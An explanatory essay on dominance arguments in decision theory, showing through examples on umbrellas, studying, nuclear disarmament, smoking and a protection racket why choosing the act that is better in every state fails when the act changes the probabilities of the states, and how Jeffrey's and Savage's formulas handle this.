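# Dominance Arguments When the Act Changes the Probabilities of the States

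## What a dominance argument is

A dominance argument is a way to reason about a choice between two acts when the person choosing doesn't know which of several situations she is in. She considers each situation in turn, finds that the same act gives the better result in all of them, and concludes that this act is the better choice. This is one of the most basic patterns of argument in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and values. People also use it, without the name, when they say that something is worth doing "either way".

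This reasoning is often sound, but it can go wrong when the choice itself changes how probable the situations are. The literature contains arguments of this form for giving up nuclear weapons, for smoking, for ignoring air-raid precautions and, more recently, for leaving out safety work on artificial intelligence. Some were meant seriously, and others were constructed as examples of bad reasoning. Judging them requires a few terms, which are easiest to learn from a choice where the reasoning is sound.

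### A small decision table

A woman is leaving home on a cloudy morning. She owns a light umbrella and a heavy one that leaks a little, and she can take either or neither. It will rain or stay dry, and her choice doesn't affect which.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the light umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Take the heavy umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| Leave both at home | −10 | 0 |

The first and last rows come from *Decision Theory*, a draft textbook chapter by Michael Titelbaum; the heavy umbrella row is added here. The rows are the acts the agent can choose, and the columns are the states, the ways the world may be. Thoma describes states as conditions outside the agent's control. The states form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them holds. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as walking to work wet. The number in each cell is the outcome's utility, which measures how much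 the agent values it, on a scale where each unit is worth as much to her as any other.

Probability here means her degree of confidence. Say she has heard the forecast and gives rain a probability of 0.3. The conditional probability of rain given an act, written P(rain | act), is the probability of rain supposing she does that act. Formally, it is the probability that it rains and she does the act, divided by the probability that she does the act. It is 0.3 in every row, because her umbrella doesn't affect the weather and her choice gives her no evidence about it beyond the forecast.

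To get the expected utility of an act, she multiplies each utility in the act's row by the probability of its column and adds the results. Taking the light umbrella has an expected utility of 0 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.7 = −0.7. Taking the heavy one comes to −1.7 and leaving both at home to −3, so she should take the light one.

Her reasons for rejecting the two alternatives differ. Leaving both umbrellas at home is worse than taking the light one only because rain is likely enough. If the probability of rain were below 1/11, about 9 percent, going without would be better. The threshold also depends on her tastes. If getting wet lowered her utility by 5 units instead of 10, it would be 1/6. She can reject the heavy umbrella without calculating a threshold, because it is worse than the light one whether or not it rains, and so worse at any probability of rain.

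### Strict and weak dominance

Act A strictly dominates act B if A's outcome is better than B's in every state. A weakly dominates B if A's outcome is never worse and is better in at least one state. The light umbrella strictly dominates the heavy one. If the heavy one did not leak, the two would be equally good in the rain and the light one would dominate only weakly. Weak dominance gives a slightly weaker result, because someone certain of rain would have no reason to prefer either umbrella. She assigns probability zero to the only state in which they differ.

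Dominance arguments are appealing because they require little information. The agent needs no probabilities, so two people who disagree about the forecast can still agree about the heavy umbrella. The agent also needs no exact utilities, only a ranking of the outcomes within each column, and can reach a decision without comparing a wet walk in one column with a needless burden in the other. Some theorists consider dominance secure enough to build on. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory Without Representation Theorems*, uses it as the starting point for justifying a version of expected-value theory.

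Expected utility also explains why the argument works in a case like this one. For two states, the difference between the acts is

EU(A) − EU(B) = P(S₁) × [u(A, S₁) − u(B, S₁)] + P(S₂) × [u(A, S₂) − u(B, S₂)].

If A strictly dominates B, both brackets are positive. The probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, so the whole expression is positive and A has the higher expected utility. But the formula is correct only if P(S₁) is the same for both acts. Otherwise the terms cannot be paired this way, and positive brackets do not guarantee that A has the higher expected utility.

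### Savage's framework

The table in its modern form goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, and an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl is best, using the saucer is second because the saucer then needs washing, and throwing the egg away is worst. If the egg is rotten, the order is reversed. As in most decisions, no act dominates any other, so the cook has to think about how likely the egg is to be rotten.

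The cook might also be unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet. Savage handled this by splitting the columns to make four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Uncertainty about what an act will lead to then becomes uncertainty about which state obtains. This means that the person drawing the table chooses the columns.

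A claim of dominance also depends on how the cells are described, so their contents need the same care. Savage imagined someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, without knowing whether the picnic will be near water. If the cells hold only "owns a bathing suit" and "owns a tennis racket", the ranking of those two results seems to reverse from column to column. Savage replied that the outcomes are a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, and that owning the suit is not yet an outcome.

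Savage's best-known example of the reasoning concerns a businessman who is thinking of buying a property. The outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he buys without waiting to find out. Savage called the principle behind this the sure-thing principle: if a person would not prefer one act to another on learning that some event obtains, and would not prefer it on learning that the event does not obtain, then she does not prefer it now. He wrote, "I know of no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance," with the possible exception of the assumption that preferences form a consistent order.

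The principle is slightly more general than the comparison of umbrellas. Once the businessman knows who has won, he may still not know what the property will be worth, so he is comparing acts under partial information rather than final outcomes. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that one of Savage's formal postulates amounts to dominance among acts when the agent learns only which event obtains, and another amounts to dominance among outcomes when no uncertainty remains.

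The version for partial information is more disputed, largely because of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, which *Decision Theory* presents as a lottery with 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble in which 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. If those 89 tickets are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people now prefer ten chances of $5 million to eleven chances of $1 million. In each pair, the 89 tickets pay the same under both options, so by Savage's principle they should not affect the preference. But neither option dominates the other in either pair, so Allais's example doesn't count against the simple state-by-state comparison of outcomes. Baccelli and Hartmann report a widely held view that this simple comparison is essentially uncontroversial, though they consider that view debatable.

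### One probability for each column

Savage's formula for expected utility assigns each state a single probability and uses it for every act, so the table can't show that an act makes a state more or less likely. This is harmless when the choice is whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the chance of rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a case where the omission matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study.

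In Titelbaum's version of the table, passing is worth 20 without study and 18 with it, while failing is worth −3 without study and −5 with it. Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so it is strictly dominant. But suppose the student has a 0.8 probability of passing if he studies and 0.3 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × (−5) = 13.4, and not studying has 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−3) = 3.9. The dominance argument gives terrible advice even though both of its comparisons are correct. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same example to teach the rule that the states in an adequate table must be independent of the acts.

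Savage's businessman example has the same problem. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells a variant by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which the election is for mayor and the purchase would improve the Democrat's chances. Suppose the businessman thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. Then buying before the election can be a terrible deal because it makes that disaster more likely, even if buying after the election would be a good deal whoever won.

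The mathematics includes the condition that acts and states are independent, but it is unclear how far Savage saw this. According to Titelbaum, he recognised the limitation and required independence. Pearl writes that nobody knows whether Savage was aware of the flaw, since the presidential example tacitly assumes that one purchase cannot sway the vote.

Stage migration, which Pearl cites, is a medical version of this failure. Imagine five people who will live to 50, 60, 70, 80 and 80. Doctors know that the first two are ill, so the average lifespan is 55 among those known to be ill and about 77 among the rest. A better test then reveals that the third person is also ill, and the averages rise to 60 and 80, though nobody will live any longer. The test has only changed how many people are in each group, much as studying changes the probability of "pass".

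States can be evidentially or causally independent of acts. They are evidentially independent if each state has the same probability conditional on every act, so that P(S | A) = P(S | B). They are causally independent if no available act has any influence on which state obtains. The two kinds of independence usually go together. Studying helps to bring about a pass and is also a reason to expect one, while taking an umbrella neither causes rain nor, for someone who has already heard the forecast, indicates it. But an act can be a sign of something it does not cause. A neighbour who has missed the forecast may reasonably take the umbrella as a sign of rain, even though carrying it does not cause rain. Jeffrey repaired the dominance argument by adding a premise of independence, and causal and evidential decision theorists have disagreed ever since about which kind it should be.

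A few philosophers would restrict dominance even where the states are independent of the acts. Timothy Luke Williamson's 2021 thesis, for example, treats dominance principles as tools for particular domains. The student's mistake doesn't call for so radical a doubt. Every cell of his table was accurate, but he still drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the argument needs another premise to get from "better in every state" to "better".

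## Nuclear disarmament: Jeffrey's example of an invalid dominance argument

Jeffrey stated the missing premise in *The Logic of Decision* (1965; second edition 1983). The first chapter has a section titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy", whose example was a live political question in those years. A nation must choose between arming itself with nuclear weapons and disarming, and afterwards there will be either war or peace.

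An advocate of disarmament can argue that disarming is better whether war comes or peace lasts. A war without nuclear weapons will be less destructive, and a peace without them will be better because nobody will have to live with the danger of nuclear accidents. Titelbaum's retelling in *Decision Theory* adds that the rival nation will disarm too. The argument needs some such assumption, because a nation that disarmed alone might do worse in a war than an armed one, and then disarming would not be better in both war and peace.

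The utilities in this table are illustrative.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0 | 80 |
| Disarm | 20 | 100 |

Disarming is better by 20 in each column, so it strictly dominates arming. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post that works through Jeffrey's opening pages, notes that an advocate may say the exact values don't matter as long as disarming comes out ahead in both columns. The post's author used to argue this way but now doubts the comparison in the war column, because countries that had disarmed would probably start making the weapons again. Disarmament might then do little more than lower tensions for a while and prevent some accidents. Jeffrey's objection, by contrast, applies even if both comparisons are correct.

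The usual case for nuclear weapons is that they deter war. Suppose the nation's leaders think that war has a probability of 0.1 if they arm and 0.5 if they disarm. Arming will very probably lead to an outcome worth 80, while disarming is an even gamble between 20 and 100, worth only 60 on average. Arming is the better choice mainly because peace with the weapons is much better than war without them. Someone who compares the acts one column at a time never compares those two outcomes, because they are in different columns.

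Titelbaum likens the case to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. The baseball player David Justice had a better batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, yet Jeter had the better average over the two years. Both men hit better in 1996, and Jeter had a much higher proportion of his at-bats that year than Justice did. Similarly, a nation that arms is more likely to end up in the column where both acts do well.

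Titelbaum also finds the mistake in Shakespeare's *Henry V*. Before the battle, Westmoreland wishes for ten thousand more men, and the king replies that he wouldn't want even one more. He argues that if his men are going to die, they are already enough of a loss to their country, and if they are going to live, fewer men means a greater share of honour for each. He ignores that ten thousand more men would improve their chances of living.

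### The extra premise and the advocate's reply

According to Jeffrey, the dominant act is the better one if "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". This is the premise of evidential independence, with "conditions" as his word for states. Anyone who believes in deterrence will deny this premise, because they think disarming makes war more likely. Without it, the advocate of disarmament has shown that disarming is better given war and better given peace, but not that it is better overall.

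Jeffrey is criticising the argument, not disarmament. Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, quotes the first page of the book, where Jeffrey explains that the probabilities and utilities are the agent's own, "irrespective of factual or moral justification". The theory does not determine whether deterrence works. Someone who thinks war is equally likely with or without the weapons can accept the premise, and for her the dominance argument is sound. Someone who rejects the premise may still favour disarmament for other reasons.

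According to *Commonplaces and Comments 5*, Jeffrey also allows the advocate a reply. She can concede that the weapons deter deliberate attacks but add that they make accidental war more likely. If the two effects cancel out, war is equally probable under both acts and her argument holds. The point about peacetime accidents is different, because accidents that don't start a war make peace with the weapons less pleasant and so affect the utilities, while accidents that start one affect the probabilities.

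The reply can succeed even if the effects only partly cancel. Suppose that arming leaves a 0.1 probability of deliberate war and adds some probability of accidental war, while disarming leaves the total at 0.5. The premise is true only if the added probability is 0.4. But once the added probability exceeds 0.15, the total for an armed nation exceeds 0.25, and the expected utility of arming falls below the 60 that disarming offers. If it is between 0.15 and 0.4, the advocate is right to favor disarming, but the premise of her dominance argument is still false. She then has to defend her probability estimates, which the dominance argument had seemed to make unnecessary.

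People disagreed at the time about whether accidental war and deterrence are separate matters. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, argued in a 1960 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine that decisions cause wars and an accident can at most trigger a decision, so deterrence also applies to accidental war. If Schelling was right, the risk of accidental war depends on how strongly the weapons discourage a frightened government from striking first, so the advocate can't treat that risk as a fixed consequence of having the weapons.

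### Jeffrey's formula

Savage's formula gives each state one probability, whatever the act, so it cannot represent the leaders' belief in deterrence. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) describes Jeffrey's change as adding a second table, which gives the probability of each state for each act.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Disarm | 0.5 | 0.5 |

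Each row adds up to one, since there will be either war or peace whatever the nation does. The evidential expected utility of an act A, written V(A), combines the two tables. For every state S, multiply the probability of S given A by the utility of doing A in S, and add the results:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S).

The sign Σ means a sum over all the states. For the two acts this gives

V(arm) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72

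V(disarm) = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60.

The formula also matters where no act is dominant. In another of Jeffrey's examples, which Titelbaum retells, a guest must bring either white or red wine to a dinner of chicken or beef. White wine is worth 1 with chicken and −1 with beef, and red is worth 0 with chicken and 1 with beef. If the guest thought chicken had a probability of 0.75 regardless of the wine, white would be the better choice, at 0.5 against 0.25. But suppose the guest is 75 percent confident that the host will serve the meat that suits whichever wine the guest brings. Then V(white) is still 0.5, but V(red) rises to 0.75, so the guest should bring red.

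With this formula it is easy to prove that Jeffrey's premise is enough. Let A strictly dominate B, and let every state have the same probability given either act, so that P(S | A) = P(S | B) = p(S). Then

V(A) − V(B) = Σ p(S) × [u(A, S) − u(B, S)].

This extends the two-umbrella formula to any number of states. The sum is positive for the same reason as before, so V(A) is greater than V(B).

When the premise holds for all the available acts, the probability of a state given an act equals the state's unconditional probability. V then equals expected utility in Savage's theory, as Schwarz shows in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The two theories can lead to different choices only when some state is more probable given one act than given another.

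### Separating the gain from the shift in probability

The proof fails for disarmament because the two acts come with different probabilities. If a nation could arm and still face the same risk of war as a disarmed one, it would have an even chance of 0 and 80, for an expected value of 40. Disarming has an expected value of 60, which is 20 higher, and this is the advantage the advocate had in mind. But in the example, arming lowers the risk of war, which raises its expected value by 32, to 72. Disarming is therefore worse by 12.

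The same steps work for any two acts. Start with the difference in expected utility,

V(A) − V(B) = Σ P(S | A) u(A, S) − Σ P(S | B) u(B, S),

then subtract and add the value B would have with A's probabilities, Σ P(S | A) u(B, S). Grouping the terms gives

V(A) − V(B) = Σ P(S | A) [u(A, S) − u(B, S)] + Σ [P(S | A) − P(S | B)] u(B, S).

The first sum is the gain within states, which is positive if A strictly dominates B. The second sum is the effect of shifting probability between states. It can be positive, negative or zero, and a dominance argument does not establish which. Evidential independence makes it zero.

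With two states and an equal advantage in both, the formula becomes very short. Let d be the amount by which the dominant act is better within each state. Let g be the gap between the good state and the bad one, which is then the same for both acts. Let Δ be the amount by which the dominant act raises the probability of the bad state. The first sum is d, because the probabilities add up to one. In the second, the bad state gains Δ of probability and the good state loses it, which costs Δ × g. So

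V(A) − V(B) = d − Δg.

For disarmament this is 20 − 0.4 × 80 = −12, as before. The dominant act is still better as long as Δ is less than d/g, which here is 20/80, or 0.25. If the probability of war is 0.1 for an armed nation, disarming has the higher expected utility as long as the probability of war for a disarmed nation is below 0.35.

Titelbaum uses different numbers for the same example. Arming is worth −100 in war and 0 in peace, while disarming is worth −50 in war and 50 in peace. The probability of war is 0.1 for an armed nation and 0.8 for a disarmed one. The formula also applies to the student who reasoned that studying was wasted effort whether or not he passed.

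| Dominant act | d | g | Δ | d − Δg | Break-even shift, d/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming, with the utilities above | 20 | 80 | 0.4 | −12 | 0.25 |
| Disarming, with Titelbaum's numbers | 50 | 100 | 0.7 | −20 | 0.5 |
| Not studying | 2 | 23 | 0.5 | −9.5 | about 0.09 |

The student's argument is the easiest to overturn. The difference between passing and failing matters more than eleven times as much to him as the effort he saves, so a drop of 9 percentage points in his chance of passing is enough to cancel the saving. In general, when a dominant act offers a small advantage and the states differ greatly in value, even a slight effect on the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

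If the advantage varies from state to state, the calculation requires the long formula. Schmidtz and Wright reproduce a table by the philosopher Robert Nozick in which act 1 is worth 10 in the first state and 4 in the second, and act 2 is worth 8 and 3. Suppose the first state has a probability of 0.2 given act 1 and 0.8 given act 2. Then V(act 1) is 5.2 and V(act 2) is 7, so the dominated act is better by 1.8. In the formula, this difference comes from act 1 gaining 1.2 within states and losing 3 through the shift in probabilities.

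One could also start from act 2's probabilities and measure the shift with act 1's utilities. The gain would then be 1.8 and the loss 3.6, with the same total. So when the advantage differs between states, the sizes of the gain and loss depend partly on the order of calculation, and only their sum matters for the choice.

### Which inferences about preference are valid

Jeffrey gives a general definition of validity for such arguments in *Decision*, the fourth chapter of the online book *Probabilistic Thinking*. The chapter treats both acts and states as propositions, which can be true or false. The desirability of a proposition is the utility the agent expects supposing it is true, which for an act equals V. To prefer A to B is to give A the higher desirability. An inference about preferences is valid if its conclusion is true for every assignment of probabilities and utilities that makes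 all its premises true, so a single assignment with true premises and a false conclusion refutes it.

With the numbers in the disarmament example, it is true that disarming with war is preferable to arming with war, and that disarming with peace is preferable to arming with peace. But the conclusion that disarming is preferable to arming is false, even though both premises are true.

The chapter also uses a counterexample to refute the tempting inference that anyone who prefers A's truth to B's must prefer B's falsity to A's. Jeffrey imagines a person who prefers death to dishonour and means to commit suicide if dishonoured. A is the proposition that she is dead tomorrow, and B that she is dishonoured today.

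| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonoured and dead | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dead but not dishonoured | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dishonoured and alive | 0.01 | −100 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 10 |

Death has a desirability of 0.5, since the two cases in which she dies are equally likely and worth 0 and 1. Dishonour has a desirability of about −2.9, because it carries a small chance of the outcome she dreads most, living on dishonoured. So she prefers death to dishonour. By the inference, she should prefer escaping dishonour to staying alive. But she prefers staying alive, which has a desirability of 6.8, to escaping dishonour, which has a desirability of 5.5.

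The reason is again the conditional probabilities. If she is alive tomorrow, she has almost certainly not been dishonoured, because otherwise she would have killed herself. If she escapes dishonour, she still has an even chance of dying from some other cause. Staying alive is therefore better news than escaping dishonour, although living with dishonour is the worst case in the table.

Jeffrey compares this argument with a valid inference. If propositions A and B can't both be true, and A is at least as desirable as B, then "A or B" is no more desirable than A and no less desirable than B. This follows because the desirability of "A or B" is w times the desirability of A plus (1 − w) times the desirability of B, where w is the probability of A given that A or B is true. This weighted average can't lie outside the two values.

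The utilities alone determine only a range for each act's expected utility. Disarming will be followed by either war or peace, so its expected utility lies between 20 and 100. The expected utility of arming lies between 0 and 80. These ranges overlap, and where each act falls in its range depends on the probability of war given that act. Dominance guarantees only that disarming has the higher expected utility when the two probabilities are equal.

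### When the conclusion holds without independence

Jeffrey wrote that the dominant act is better if the states have the same probabilities whichever act is chosen. He did not write "only if", and the dominant act can also be better when the probabilities differ.

One act superdominates another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best outcome. An act's expected utility can't be lower than the utility of its worst outcome or higher than that of its best. So the superdominant act has at least as high an expected utility as the other whatever the probabilities are, and a higher one if its worst outcome is better than the other's best.

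Disarming doesn't superdominate arming in the table above, since war without the weapons is worth 20 and peace with them is worth 80. It would for someone who thinks having nuclear weapons is so wrong that even war without them is better than peace with them. For her, disarming might be worth 90 in war and 170 in peace, while arming stays at 0 and 80. The advantage d is then 90 and the gap g is 80, so the break-even shift is greater than one. No change in probability can be that large, so she can accept everything that supporters of arming believe about deterrence and still prefer to disarm.

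If the probabilities can take any values, nothing weaker than superdominance is enough. Suppose some outcome of B is better than some outcome of A. If A is almost certain to lead to the worse outcome and B to the better one, B has the higher expected utility. An advocate who argues from the utilities alone that disarming is better whatever the probabilities must therefore show superdominance, not just that disarming is better in each column.

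She can also win if disarming does not make war more likely. Suppose that the weapons provoke an arms race and a crisis, and that war has a probability of 0.6 if the nation is armed and 0.5 if it is disarmed. The premise of equal probabilities is false, but the shift now favours disarming, which is better by 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 28 instead of the 20 that equal probabilities would give.

The same is true with any number of states. If A dominates B, and choosing A instead of B only shifts probability from states where B does worse to states where B does better, then the second sum in the long formula can't be negative. To apply this, the agent only needs to be confident about the direction of the shift, not the exact probabilities. If the shift goes the other way, she needs to know whether it is small enough for A to still be better, which requires both probabilities and utilities.

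All these conditions concern how probable the states are given each act. None of them involves causes, and Jeffrey intended this. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, writes that Jeffrey's system was originally meant to handle states that depend on acts without using causal concepts. One section of Jeffrey's book is titled "Our Theory Is Noncausal".

The disarmament example gives little reason to object, because the leaders who expect less war if they arm also think that arming would prevent war. But arming can be evidence that war is likely even if it reduces the risk. A foreign observer who learns that a nation is arming may come to think war more likely, since nations arm when they fear an attack.

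## Smoking and cancer: redrawing the states

Jeffrey corrected the argument for disarmament by keeping its columns and letting their probabilities vary with the act. Someone who prefers Savage's simpler formula, with one probability per column, can replace the columns instead. Whether to smoke is a good case for comparing the two methods because both are easy to carry out and give the same answer.

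A woman who would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to start. The pleasure is worth 10 to her and escaping cancer is worth 90.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 100 |
| Abstain | 0 | 90 |

Schmidtz and Wright give the same table with letters instead of numbers. Smoking is better by 10 in each column, so it strictly dominates abstaining. A smoker could argue that if she is going to get cancer, she may as well enjoy her cigarettes first, and if she isn't, they will do her no harm.

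Suppose she thinks that cancer has a probability of 0.20 if she smokes and 0.02 if she abstains. These figures are illustrative, and she believes that smoking itself causes the whole difference. Jeffrey's formula gives

V(smoke) = 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 100 = 82

V(abstain) = 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 90 = 88.2.

The dominated act is better by 6.2, since the added risk of cancer costs her 16.2 and the pleasure is worth only 10.

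### States that don't depend on the act

A follower of Savage can reply that "cancer" and "no cancer" are the wrong states. Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3: Causal Decision Theory*, gives this reply to a similar argument for going to a blues festival instead of studying. Whether the woman gets cancer is partly a result of what she does, so it belongs among the outcomes. The states can instead describe how her body would respond to each choice, which she can't influence.

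| | Cancer either way (0.02) | Cancer only if she smokes (0.18) | No cancer either way (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Abstain | 0 | 90 | 90 |

If smoking never prevents a cancer, the two risks determine the column probabilities. In the first column she would get cancer even if she abstained, so its probability is her risk as an abstainer, 0.02. She would get cancer as a smoker in either of the first two columns, so their probabilities add up to her risk as a smoker, 0.20, which leaves 0.18 for the second. The third column has the remaining 0.80.

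Her choice doesn't affect these probabilities. If her body is one that would develop cancer only from smoking, then smoking will give her cancer, but it won't have made her body that way. So Savage's formula now applies:

EU(smoke) = 0.02 × 10 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.80 × 100 = 82

EU(abstain) = 0.02 × 0 + 0.18 × 90 + 0.80 × 90 = 88.2.

The values are the same as before, but smoking no longer dominates. It is still better by 10 in the outer columns, but abstaining is better by 80 in the middle column. The first table did not show this comparison because it put a smoker's cancer and an abstainer's good health in different columns. Smoking is therefore the better choice only if the middle column has a probability below 1/9, or about 11 percent.

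### Dominance depends on the partition

Every entry in both tables is true, but smoking dominates in only one of them. A suitable choice of columns can even make abstaining dominant. For example, the two states could be that a coin someone tosses tomorrow in another city lands heads, and that it lands tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 82 | 82 |
| Abstain | 88.2 | 88.2 |

Here each cell contains the expected utility of the act given how the coin lands, so the acts are compared under partial information, as in the case of Savage's businessman. Abstaining is better whether the coin lands heads or tails. So one dominance argument favors smoking and another favors abstaining, and all the comparisons in both are correct. The difference between the arguments is that the probability of heads is the same whether or not she smokes, whereas cancer is ten times as likely if she smokes.

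The coin argument reaches the right conclusion but is useless in practice, because she has to calculate both expected utilities before she can fill in its cells. It does show that a dominance claim is incomplete without a reason for its partition.

Two partitions that are both evidentially independent of the acts can't support opposite dominance arguments, because the dominant act on each would have the higher V, and V doesn't change with the partition. One partition may still show dominance where the other shows none, as with the coin table and the table of bodily responses.

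### Why V is the same on every partition

According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Jeffrey's formula gives an act the same value on any partition whatever. To see why, take two partitions, one with states S and the other with states T. The value in a cell of the S table should be the average of what the act is worth in that state if each T holds:

u(A, S) = Σ P(T | A and S) × u(A, S, T).

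Multiplying by P(S | A) and adding over all the S states gives

V(A) = Σ P(S and T | A) × u(A, S, T),

where the sum covers every combination of an S with a T. Starting from the T table leads to the same expression, so both tables give the same V.

This requires the cells to hold consistent values. Suppose she merges the first two columns of the redrawn table into a single state, "smoking would give her cancer", with a probability of 0.20. The smoker's cell is still 10. An abstainer in this state has a one in ten chance of cancer, so the abstainer's cell should hold the average, 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81. Abstaining is then worth 0.20 × 81 + 0.80 × 90 = 88.2, as before. If she wrote 0 in that cell because this is the "cancer" column, she would value abstaining at 72 and wrongly decide to smoke.

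V is the same even on a partition that depends heavily on the act. Suppose one state is that her health matches what people would predict from her habit: she smokes and gets cancer, or abstains and doesn't. This state has a probability of 0.20 if she smokes and 0.98 if she abstains. Smoking is then worth 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 100, and abstaining 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 0, which are again 82 and 88.2. Neither act dominates in this table even though its states depend on the acts, so the absence of dominance is no evidence that a partition is good.

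Savage's formula doesn't have this property. It favors smoking by 10 on the first smoking table, whatever single probability she gives to cancer, and abstaining by 6.2 on the redrawn table. Anyone using it therefore has to find suitable states before calculating, whereas Jeffrey's formula can be used with whichever states are convenient.

However, Jeffrey's formula needs probabilities conditional on the agent's own acts. Skyrms calls assigning probabilities to acts an innovation that may provoke varying reactions, but sees an advantage in it for sequential decisions. The same event can be a consequence at one time, an act at another and part of the state of the world later. Starting to smoke, for instance, may be a consequence of the company someone keeps at school, an act when she lights the first cigarette, and a fact about her past that bears on other decisions by the time she is fifty.

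### Paying to protect a parked car

The philosopher James Joyce gives another example in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). A driver parks in a rough neighbourhood, and a stranger offers to "protect" the car for a fee. The driver refuses, reasoning that the windscreen will either be smashed or not, and that not paying is cheaper in both cases.

Suppose the fee is $10 and a new windscreen costs $400. Refusing then saves $10 whether or not the windscreen is smashed. But the stranger's threat is meant to make the damage depend on the refusal. The redrawn table includes this dependence, which a table with only the columns "smashed" and "intact" leaves out.

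| | Smashed either way | Smashed only if the driver refuses | Intact either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | −400 | 0 |

Paying is better by $390 in the middle column and worse by $10 in the others. If the driver cares only about the money, paying is the better choice when the middle column's probability is above 2.5 percent. If the driver also hates giving in to extortion, and avoiding it is worth $90 to him, the threshold rises to 25 percent. In both cases the driver has to judge what the stranger would do if refused.

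### How many states, and how probable?

Redrawing the states was easy for the smoker because she had only two acts and two results. Suppose instead that she can smoke zero, five, ten, twenty or forty cigarettes a day, and that the result can be no cancer, treatable cancer or fatal cancer. A state now has to specify one of three results for each of five acts, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible states. If she assumes that smoking more never leads to a better result, 21 remain. Jeffrey's formula needs only fifteen numbers, the probabilities of each result given each act.

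The probabilities of the new states can also be impossible to learn. The smoker's table left out a fourth pattern, in which she gets cancer only if she abstains. If this pattern has probability r, then keeping the overall risks at 0.20 and 0.02 requires probabilities of 0.02 − r for "cancer either way", 0.18 + r for "only if she smokes", and 0.80 − r for "no cancer either way". Any r between 0 and 0.02 fits the risks equally well. Even a perfect experiment couldn't determine r, because nobody can both smoke for a lifetime and abstain for a lifetime.

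The decision doesn't depend on r. Briggs shows that when each state lists what would result from every act, Savage's formula reduces to a sum of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the probability that the outcome would result if the agent did the act. The columns in which a smoker gets cancer have a total probability of (0.02 − r) + (0.18 + r), which is 0.20 for any r. The expected utilities therefore remain 82 and 88.2.

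This answers the objection about unknown probabilities, but it also makes the redrawing seem roundabout. The woman started with the risks of 0.20 and 0.02, used them to construct the column probabilities, and then added those probabilities to get the same risks back. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a version of Jeffrey's method that leaves out states and multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act. The redrawn table is still a useful reply to someone impressed by the dominance argument, because it contains the column in which smoking is worse.

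### What the agent has to know

Redrawing the states is also difficult if no fact determines what would have happened. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a choice between £10 for certain and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent takes the £10, nobody tosses the coin. States that cover both acts would have to include how the coin would have landed, but it is doubtful whether an untossed coin would have landed in any particular way. The value of the toss is simple to calculate without states, as 0.5 × £20 = £10.

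A follower of Savage can allow states that specify chances instead of definite results, and one of Briggs's formulas does this. Suppose the woman doesn't know whether smoking is harmless, leaving her risk of cancer at 0.02, or harmful, raising it to 0.20. Her choice doesn't affect which is true. If smoking is harmless, smoking is worth 98.2 and abstaining 88.2. If it is harmful, the values are 82 and 88.2, as before. She should abstain if she is more than about 62 percent confident that smoking is harmful.

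Schmidtz and Wright recommend a partition like this one, with the columns "smoking doesn't cause cancer" and "smoking causes cancer", because it directs attention to the question that matters. But they give a smoker in the second column the full loss from cancer. With the utilities used here, smoking would be worth 100 in the first column and 10 in the second, and abstaining would be worth 90 in both, so she should abstain once she is more than 11 percent confident that smoking causes cancer. That threshold would be right if smoking gave cancer to everyone who smoked. If smoking only raises the risk to 0.20, the threshold is far too low, and the partition can mislead even though its states are suitable.

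To choose any of these partitions, the agent has to make causal judgments about what her act can influence and what would happen if she chose differently. Jeffrey's supporters see this as a serious drawback. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while many philosophers regard causal influence as unclear, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. According to *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey observed that people often think about real decisions using states that depend on their acts, and worried that they might sometimes be unable to find states that don't.

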